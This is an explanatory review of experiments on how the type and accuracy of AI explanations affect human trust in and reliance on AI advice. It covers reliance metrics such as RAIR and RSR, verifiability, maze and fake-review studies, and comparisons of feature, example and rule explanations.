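# How the type and accuracy of explanations affect trust in and reliance on AI recommendations

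## What a recommendation study measures

AI systems now advise people on many decisions they used to make alone, such as whether a mole is cancerous, whether a news story is true, or whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. Usually the system proposes an answer for one case at a time, and a person makes the final decision. Researchers call the proposed answer advice or a recommendation, which in this field does not mean a suggested film or product.

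People and AI systems often make different mistakes, so a person who followed the AI's advice when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong would do better than either alone. This is hard when the AI gives only an answer, because nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong. Many researchers hoped explanations would help. They expected a bad answer to often come with a visibly bad reason, which would let the person catch the mistake.

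Many groups have run experiments on how explanations affect trust in and reliance on AI recommendations. These experiments look similar but measure different things, which accounts for some of the disagreement in their results.

### One trial, in two designs

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to pick out fake hotel reviews. Participants first marked each review as genuine or fake on their own and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's label and could keep or change their answer. Half saw only the label, while the other half also saw the review with certain words coloured by how strongly each had pushed the model towards "genuine" or "fake". Each participant judged sixteen reviews for a bonus of 12 cents per right answer, and they were not told their score during the task.

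The model got about 86% of reviews right overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of those they showed. A study needs plenty of wrong advice to measure how people handle it, but this selection made the adviser much worse than any that people would put to use.

This is the two-step design, in which participants answer, see the advice, and answer again. In a one-step design, the advice is on the screen from the start. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a one-step design to study fact-checking with 208 crowdworkers. The screen showed a claim, the AI's verdict on it, the AI's certainty as a percentage, an explanation, and two evidence documents that the participant could open. Each person had five minutes to choose between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". The researchers had first asked whether the claim was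 true or false, but they changed the question because people in pilot sessions concentrated on the evidence and neglected the AI. Participants in the final study therefore judged the advice, whereas the people reading hotel reviews judged the case, so "accuracy" does not mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

The two-step design shows what the advice changed, because the researcher knows the person's initial answer. But it also alters the task, since people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and in many workplaces nobody settles on an answer before seeing the AI's. For these reasons, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) analyses the one-step design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) nevertheless found multi-step designs in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The share across the whole field is probably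 lower, because the review included only studies that used behaviour to measure whether people relied on the right advice, and the common measures of this require an initial answer.

Experimenters vary the explanation, which can take several forms. A feature explanation marks the words, pixels or variables that most influenced the output, like the coloured words in the hotel reviews. An example-based explanation shows similar cases with known answers. A rule explanation states a condition that leads to the label. A text explanation gives a reason in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. Other names are common. For example, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls marked words "highlight explanations" and reasoning traces "chain-of-thought".

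### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire on which participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". They measure reliance by watching what participants do with the advice.

Trust and reliance do not always occur together. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one piece of advice as wrong. Time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgement also affect the decision, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

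In the hotel review study, participants who saw the coloured words took correct advice more often than the others, yet they rated their trust in the AI at an average of 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 in the group without explanations. People who trusted the AI more did switch to its correct answers more often, but they also gave up correct answers of their own more often. A designer who raised trust scores therefore could not tell from the scores whether anyone's decisions had improved.

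A designer should want appropriate reliance, which means that users follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

### RAIR and RSR

The obvious way to measure appropriate reliance is to take all the cases with right advice and count how often the person ended up agreeing with it, then take the cases with wrong advice and count the rejections. Schemmer and colleagues object that this mixes up two things. If the person and the AI both thought a review was fake, the person "followed" the advice only in the sense that they would have said the same anyway. So they keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and they compute two ratios:

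RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. Under-reliance lowers RAIR, and over-reliance lowers RSR. Nobody expects a person to score 1 on both, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect. Both ratios also assume that a task has one right answer and that a person either accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have tried such measures mostly on classification tasks, where those conditions hold.

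In an invented example, an AI and a person each judge 100 cases with two possible labels. The AI is right in 70 cases. The person's first answer is wrong in 30 of those, and the person switches after seeing the advice in 21, so RAIR is 21/30 = 0.70. The AI is wrong in the other 30 cases. The person's first answer is right in 20 of those, and the person keeps it in 12, so RSR is 12/20 = 0.60. In the remaining 50 cases, the person's first answer matches the AI's, and the person keeps it.

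The person alone scores 60 and the AI alone 70. Together they score 73: the 40 cases both had right, plus 21, plus 12. Researchers call this complementary performance, because the pair does better than either member. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for beating the AI:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong (20 in the example), and CA is the number in which the person was first wrong and the AI right (30). The left side is 12, the number of AI errors the person corrected. The right side is 9, the number of times the person rejected correct advice. The pair therefore gets 3 more cases right than the AI alone. To also outscore the person alone, the pair must gain more correct answers than it loses when the person switches to the AI's answer. Here it gains 21 and loses 8.

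In a one-step study of the same 100 cases, the researcher would see the final answer match the AI's label 79 times, but couldn't tell that in 50 of those cases the person would have given that answer anyway.

The person in this example is unusually willing to take advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. People who were initially wrong adopted correct advice only 34% of the time, while those who were initially right kept their answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. The hotel-review participants without explanations behaved similarly, with an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. When people are this reluctant to change their answers and the AI is more accurate than they are, almost anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise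 their accuracy.

### When accuracy rises and judgement does not

If adding an explanation to the 100 cases increases switching by 20 percentage points whether the AI is right or wrong, RAIR rises to 0.90 and RSR falls to 0.40.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right at the end, label only | Right at the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI only | 30 | 21 | 27 |
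| Person only | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 75 |

The explanation made the person more compliant, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between the rates of switching to right advice and to wrong advice stayed at 30 points. Total accuracy still rose by two cases in a hundred, so someone who looked only at the totals would report that the explanation helped. Accuracy rose because the AI happens to be right in 30 of the 50 disagreements, so every extra 10 points of indiscriminate switching corrects three cases and spoils two.

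If the balance were reversed, with the person right in 30 of the disagreements and the AI in 20, the same explanation would lower the pair's score from 72 to 70. Even in the favourable version, the person gives up 12 right answers instead of 8, which is serious if each case is a patient.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a real experiment with a similar outcome. Text explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The experimenters warn against taking the gain as a sign that people had become better at spotting errors.

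Schemmer and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from their own data. With coloured words, RAIR rose by about 9 points, to 0.39, while RSR fell by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. They argue that if people had merely relied on the AI more, RSR would have fallen significantly too. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because each of these figures has a standard error of about 3 points, and chance could easily account for the difference between a 9-point shift and a 2-point one.

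Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general relationship for the one-step design. Take an AI that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A person who accepts everything scores 70%, and a person who rejects everything scores 30%. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and accepts a share A of it at random, can expect to score

A × 70% + (1 − A) × 30%

which is 50% for a person who accepts half the advice and 66% for one who accepts nine-tenths. That is a gain of 16 points with no discernment at all, although a person like this can never expect to beat the AI.

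Schoeffer and colleagues also describe two hypothetical explanations that each raise decision accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first makes people more selective: they accept 30% of the advice instead of 50%, and all the advice they accept is correct. The second raises acceptance to 90%, but all the advice people still reject is correct. A researcher who measured only accuracy would rate the two explanations as equally good. Measuring only reliance is also insufficient, because a person who relies on the AI too much or too little may still do better than the AI alone. With this AI, anyone who accepts more than 40% of its advice could in principle outperform it if they chose correctly which advice to reject. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that studies should report decision accuracy and the pattern of reliance separately.

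### Too much advice, or the wrong advice

It would also be useful to know whether a person takes too much or too little advice overall, or takes it in the wrong cases. Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, is one way to find out. Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal. They compute a person's discrimination (d′) from the distance between the two switching rates, and a response bias (c), a general leaning towards or against taking advice. In their datasets, people discriminated poorly and were also too reluctant to take advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the same theory to the design of decision aids and argues that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide.

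Two researchers using different scales could disagree, from the same results, about whether an explanation made people better judges of advice. In the 100-case example, discrimination did not change when measured in percentage points. But d′ is calculated from the bell curve, on which a step from 70% to 90% counts for more than a step from 40% to 60%, so discrimination measured by d′ rises from about 0.78 to about 1.03.

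Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of reliance treats two tasks as one: knowing how often the AI is right, and working out whether it is right this time. They point to experiments in which a person and an AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This result suggests that the person used the AI too little, yet researchers often find in the same experiments that the biggest losses come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

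Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They then compare the person's score with three others. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person's first answer. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and makes the best possible choice between them. The constrained score is that of an ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the cases. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained score, which gives the points lost by taking too much or too little advice. Discrimination loss is the constrained score minus the person's real score, which gives the points lost by taking advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions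 of the distance between baseline and benchmark, but points are enough here.

Suppose, generously, that the ideal decision-maker in the 100-case example can always tell who is right. The benchmark is then 90, since only the 10 cases that both get wrong are beyond saving, and reaching it means siding with the AI in 30 of the 50 disagreements. Without the explanation the person sided with it in 29. The best possible score at that level is 89, so of the 17 points between 73 and 90, one comes from the amount of reliance and 16 come from picking the wrong cases. With the explanation the person sides with the AI in 39 disagreements, and the best possible score falls to 81. Now 9 points of loss come from over-reliance and 6 from discrimination. (The fall from 16 to 6 does not make the person a sharper judge. Someone who accepts nearly everything has few chances left to choose badly.)

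Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's group had found no benefit from explanations and suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss. If that is right, urging people to be more sceptical would have helped little, and a useful explanation would have had to show them which advice to doubt. The main calculation in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know the answers in the data, which can make human judgement look worse than it is, but Guo and colleagues say that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

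### Three things that can be right or wrong

All the measures so far sort cases by advice correctness, meaning whether the AI's label matches the truth. But an explanation can be wrong even when the label it supports is right. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) therefore varied whether the explanation was correct. They had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with the AI's label and an explanation.

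Suppose an AI labels a photograph of a male northern cardinal on a garden feeder "northern cardinal" and explains that the bird has a red crest and a black mask around the bill. The label is right, and the explanation is true of the bird. But suppose the model had learned from its training pictures that birds on feeders are usually cardinals, and would have given the same label to a sparrow in the same spot. Then the explanation is not faithful, because the 
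model did not use the crest or mask to choose the label, even though they are good grounds for it. If the explanation had mentioned white wing bars, it would have been false about the bird even though the label was right. If it had named the feeder, it would have been faithful, and a birdwatcher would have learned to be careful with this model.

Researchers do not use "faithfulness" and "correctness" consistently. Morrison and colleagues group faithfulness with the correctness of an explanation, and other papers use "correctness" to mean faithfulness. The distinction matters because participants can check only whether an explanation fits the photograph. Anyone who knows birds can look for the crest and the mask, but cannot tell from the photograph that the model relied on the feeder. Sun points out more generally that an explanation may be readable and persuasive and still misdescribe how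 the model reached its decision.

Warren and colleagues designed every explanation in their fact-checking experiment to begin by naming the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on the verdict. They obtained these explanations by prompting the language model to say why it had reached the verdict, but its answer does not establish that those passages drove the output. Participants could open the documents and see whether the evidence supported the verdict, but they could not check which parts had influenced it.

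## What adding an explanation does to reliance

The simplest experiments on explanations give two groups the same advice about the same cases, but explain the advice to only one group. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis that pooled such comparisons, found that people did better with an AI's advice and explanations than with no help, but that the explanations added little to the benefit of the advice alone. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2024) reached a similar conclusion from experiments on classification. The 2026 analysis also found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the real benefit may be smaller than the published average.

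As in the 100-case example, an explanation can change what people do with both right and wrong advice while barely changing the total, so a small average effect does not mean that explanations do nothing.

### Persuasion, checking and effort

Suppose an AI tells someone that a used car is overpriced, and adds that the mileage is high for a car of that age.

The reason may persuade the buyer just by being there. The buyer reads it, thinks it sounds sensible, and becomes more confident that the system knows about cars, so they follow the advice more readily than they would have followed the word "overpriced" alone. Because they never compare the mileage with anything, the reason is as persuasive for a wrong verdict as for a right one, so RAIR rises and RSR falls.

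Or the buyer may use the reason to check the advice. They look up the mileage of similar cars and decide whether this car's is high enough to justify the advice. If the mileage is ordinary, they have grounds to reject it. People who check should accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice, which is what designers of explanations mostly hoped for.

Checking a reason takes effort, though, and people skip it when the effort seems greater than the likely benefit. A buyer with forty cars to look at, for example, may not bother. People who skip the check judge the reason by how convincing it sounds, so even a reason they could have checked may do no more than persuade them.

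### Advisers no better than the people they advise

Early experiments seemed to favour explanations, because people who saw them made better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, often by a wide margin. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made participants follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and using the AI's answers without human input would have raised it further.

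Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law-school questions. About 100 people took part in each condition. Those judging reviews earned a bonus if they exceeded 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed part of this work.

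The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer. Others also argued for the AI's second choice, and an "adaptive" version included that second argument only when the AI's confidence was low.

On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time, which was better than the AI alone (84%) or unassisted people (82%). Those who also saw explanations for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. No form of explanation significantly raised accuracy on any of the tasks, including those the researchers had prepared by hand as an upper limit on quality. Participants rated these as more useful than the automatic ones.

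Although overall accuracy stayed flat, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer on the beer reviews and the law-school questions did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This would be expected if the explanations persuaded people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found these cases easy. Participants saw after every review whether they had been right, so they could notice the AI's obvious mistakes and learn to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering law-school questions. This account is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

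The comments also suggest that few participants used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In the review tasks, 17% reported doing so, compared with only 2% in the law-school task. Many of the others in the review tasks used the highlights to read faster. Bansal and colleagues think participants rarely checked the law-school arguments because doing so took more work.

Everyone in these experiments could see the AI's confidence, so the results show only that explanations added nothing to a confidence score. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores and explanations separately. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own prediction and the AI's, earning 5 cents for a right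 answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one.

In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw a confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. They switched to the AI's answer more often when the score was high, while participants without scores switched at about the same rate regardless of the AI's confidence. The scores therefore helped people judge when to rely on the AI, but their final answers were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so participants who rightly doubted its answer had no better one of their own.

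The second experiment replaced the scores with a bar chart showing how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues hoped that when the AI was unsure, no bar would stand out and people would become wary. But participants who saw the charts switched about as often in uncertain cases as in clear ones, and their accuracy did not improve. Each of the three groups compared had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

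### Mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to check an AI's answer, and that most experiments had given them little reason to. Reading an AI's argument about a logic question, for example, takes about as much work as answering the question. This suggests that the over-reliance in the earlier results may not be a fixed human weakness that explanations can only make worse.

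They tested this in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw a maze with four marked exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also drew its path on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully would find the mistake.

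In 10-by-10 mazes, the drawn path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, presumably because they could solve the maze by eye. In 25-by-25 mazes, any difference was too small to detect. In 50-by-50 mazes, which were slow to solve without help, people who saw the drawn path accepted wrong exits less often. Their overall accuracy was also higher in an exploratory analysis.

In a further experiment, participants got the path as a list of written directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right, up", instead of as a line. Using the list meant counting squares one word at a time. People who got written directions accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation, and more often than people who got the line.

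This is good evidence that effort matters. It also suggests that explanations do not always persuade people, since the written directions did not make them more willing to accept wrong exits either.

The researchers then tried to make errors impossible to miss by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but with so few people, the result does not show that over-reliance would disappear in a larger group.

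In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. Each participant could earn 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other.

A simple sum shows why this makes sense. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and a check always catches its mistakes and leads to the right answer. The check then improves the outcome in one case out of five, so its average value is

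(1 − 0.80) × bonus

which is 10 cents with the large bonus and 0.2 cents with the small one. Someone who finds the effort of tracing a line worth avoiding for 3 cents will trace it for the large bonus and skip it for the small one. If the only explanation is a list of directions, and reading it feels like 15 cents of work, they will skip the check in both cases.

By the same calculation, if the adviser is right 98% of the time, a check is worth only 1 cent even with the large bonus, and the same person will stop tracing lines. So people may check an accurate AI less, however good its explanations are. That is reasonable when a mistake costs them 50 cents, but less so when someone else would suffer the consequences.

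In the last experiment, people were willing to give up the most credits for explanations that made checking easier. The 76 participants repeatedly chose between working for 100 credits with only the AI's answer and working for fewer credits with an explanation too. On average, they gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

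Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge how favourable their setting was. The stakes were low, some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and a wrong answer always came with a visibly broken path. Few explanations outside the laboratory make errors so easy to see.

### What a person can verify

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize the maze finding in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which may help an engineer looking for faults but does not show a user whether that particular answer is right.

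A person can verify that the maze's exit is reachable by checking that the path the AI drew runs from the start to that exit without crossing a wall. They do not need to trust the AI or know how it found the path. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science, called NP-complete, for which finding a solution can take extremely long but checking a proposed one is quick.

Even here, checking the explanation is better for confirming the AI's answer than for ruling it out. If the AI's path goes through a wall, its reason is bad, but another path might still lead to the same exit.

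Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will be arrested again and lists the main factors behind its prediction: he is 22, has three earlier arrests, and has no job. A judge can confirm these facts from the file and still not know whether the prediction is right, because many people with the same record are never arrested again and the outcome depends on things that have not happened yet. The list would look just as sensible if the prediction were wrong. Checking it could even do harm if the judge takes the accuracy of the facts as a sign that the prediction is accurate.

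A list of factors can still expose a gross mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung. But they think such cases are rare, because an AI often makes a bad decision for a believable reason. Even when the reason is plainly bad, the answer may still be right, so the doctor learns to ignore the AI but must make the diagnosis from scratch.

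Experiments on risk prediction fit this account. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) tested predictions of income and reoffending. People predicted more accurately with the AI's help, but adding an explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. It did not make them more confident either, so the explanations seem neither to have persuaded people nor to have helped them check the AI's predictions.

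The same format of explanation can let someone verify the answer to one question but not another. One highlighted sentence from a trusted source can be enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born. A highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to show that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

The question matters too. Suppose the AI must say which of three exits has the shortest route. Drawing a route to its chosen exit no longer helps much, because the person would still have to find the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to all three would help. (The person would still have to take it on trust that each route was the shortest to its exit.)

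To support their claim, Fok and Weld went through earlier experiments and asked whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people and AI together beat either alone. Their table has 29 entries:

| Could people verify the answer? | Entries | Did the pair beat both the person and the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but also without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

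The split is almost too neat. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. A stricter test would have had other people classify the explanations without seeing the results. One of the five successes is a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed a quiz experiment by the same researchers among those where people working with the AI did not beat the AI alone. The table also marks "No" for several experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions but left them below the AI's own score. The table makes the argument more plausible, but the maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed how easy the check was and saw behaviour change with it.

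Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts it as a mistake to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose two people with identical details apply for loans, the AI recommends approving both, and one of them later defaults. By the usual definition, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the two applicants beforehand. Fok and Weld propose judging instead whether the person followed the AI when the AI was more likely to be right than the person was. They call this strategy-graded reliance, and the usual definition outcome-graded reliance. The strategy-graded standard is fairer for risk predictions, because some errors there are ones no one could detect. It is also harder to apply, because researchers must estimate how likely the person and the AI each were to be right before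 the outcome was known.

### Reasons that people could check but did not

Experiments published in 2026 support the idea that explanations often persuade, including some that people could in principle have checked.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people each judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced, based on photographs, specifications and the asking price. The AI was right about 12 of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, and others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. The gain from a written explanation was 2.1 points in the first group and 3.8 in the second.

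Across both groups, people with explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without, while their rate of overriding wrong advice fell by a statistically insignificant 2.3 points. The first change applies to three-quarters of the cases and the second to one-quarter, so the overall gain is

4.7 × 0.75 − 2.3 × 0.25

or about 2.9 points. If the AI had been right about only 4 of the 16 cars and people had reacted in the same way, explanations would have lowered accuracy by about half a point. The estimate for wrong advice is rough, since each participant saw only four such cases. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points in overriding to a rise of about 4.

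The separate verdicts were a clearer case of persuasion. The researchers made the AI right equally often whether its two verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that its advice was right. People still treated it as confirmation. When they could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. Seeing the verdicts conflict did not change what people did.

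The used-car explanations gave buyers little they could use to test the verdict. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) designed explanations that people could compare with the evidence in front of them. The 218 participants rated how well six job applicants suited a post, on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

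Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When a score was too low, the bars showing the features' effects were too low as well. In one chart, an applicant's grade and English lowered the score heavily, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected participants to notice the mismatch and move further from the score.

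Participants who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. With accurate scores, the charts made little difference. People did notice something wrong with the inaccurately low scores, but the charts did not help them notice. Across both groups, ratings differed from these scores by about 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. Participants who saw charts felt that they understood the algorithm better but did not report trusting it more, so a questionnaire on trust would have missed the charts' effect on their ratings.

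The finding about inaccurate scores comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, it limits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reason that people can check against the evidence may still lead them to a wrong answer. This may happen because comparing five bars with a CV takes longer than glancing at them. Hunsicker and colleagues also suggest that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy.

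Other recent work has also found that people became more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose over the stages. Explanations designed to persuade may do worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fewer people outscored the AI when they saw persuasive explanations from a language model than when they saw only the AI's prediction. Sun found that people who made more use of explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more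 likely to read the evidence.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) is the main exception. Experts in the study received either an AI's prediction alone or the prediction with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was about a fifth of the rate without them. In their table, Fok and Weld class such maps as explanations that do not let people verify an answer. But they also say that verification depends on what the person knows. Someone who inspects products for a living may be able to see whether the coloured area contains a defect.

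## Feature, example and rule explanations compared

Feature weights, similar past cases and rules contain different information, so each should expose different mistakes.

### One prediction in three formats

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with an AI's help. One case might be a 46-year-old truck driver who has only a high school education and works 60 hours a week. The AI predicts that he earned less than $50,000, but he actually earned more.

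A feature explanation would show a bar for each fact about him. Suppose a long bar for his education and a shorter one for his occupation point towards "less", while the bars for his age and hours point towards "more". Chen and colleagues made their bars with LIME, a program that approximates the model for inputs close to a given case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The bars show the weights. Another common program, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the features.

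A reader can see from the bars which facts counted and in which direction. They can spot a model that uses something it shouldn't, such as the person's sex, or gives too little weight to something important. But to do this, they have to know what the weights should be. For example, a reader may object to the occupation bar if they know that long-haul drivers are often well paid, but otherwise they will probably find all four bars reasonable.

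An example-based explanation shows the people in the training data whose details are closest to those of the person being assessed. Chen and colleagues showed two such people, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. Suppose both are truck drivers in their forties, and the AI predicted that both earned less than the income threshold, but both earned more. The reader then has a reason to doubt the AI, even without knowing anything about truckers' pay. The reader still can't tell which facts the AI used, and the explanation's quality depends on how well the program measures similarity. If the program counts marital status as heavily as occupation, the person it selects as most similar may have the same marital status but a very different job.

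A rule explanation would state a condition that he meets, such as "if a person has no university degree and works in transport, they earn less than $50,000". Chen and colleagues did not test rules, so this example is only an illustration. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, groups decision trees with rules because a tree is a set of if-then rules drawn as a diagram. One way to get rules is to train a small tree to imitate the model's outputs. With a rule, readers can work out what the AI would predict for someone else and what would have changed this prediction. They can also notice that a condition is missing, in this case the man's 60-hour week. But they cannot see how many of the people who fit the rule actually earn less than $50,000.

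In this case, only the examples give the reader new evidence about incomes, because the bars and the rule just describe the model. Fok and Weld criticize most explanations for the same limitation.

Studies comparing how well people understand weights and rules have had conflicting results. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found in *Rules or Weights?* that the better format depends on the data. They asked 340 people to predict an AI's output for wines or mushrooms. Weights helped more with the wines, where each measurement raised or lowered the prediction fairly steadily, and rules helped more with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. People also found rules harder to use from memory. In earlier interviews, some students had roughly multiplied and added the weights in their heads, while others only noted which factors were large and whether they raised or lowered the prediction.

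These results measure how well people can predict the AI's output. Predicting the output is a proxy task, meaning it stands in for the decision researchers care about, so the results do not show which format helps people decide whether to follow the AI.

### Judging the fat on a plate

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested how well results on a proxy task predict results on the real one. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was correct on 75% of them. In the real task, people decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. In the proxy task, other people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide.

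Both tasks used the same two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues call the first kind inductive because the reader generalises from cases, and the second deductive because the reader applies general knowledge, such as that cream cheese is fatty, to the plate. The second kind is often treated as rule-based, although an ingredient list contains no if-then statement and could equally be classed as a feature explanation.

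Of the 102 people in the real task, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its answer, and 65 saw explanations, with 12 plates in each format. People who had the AI's help were right 72% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. Those who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, and those who saw only the answer were right 68% of the time. Anyone who copied every AI answer would have scored 75%. People who saw explanations also reported higher trust, at 3.56 on a five-point scale compared with 3.17 for those who saw only the answer.

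| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Real task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: accuracy when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |
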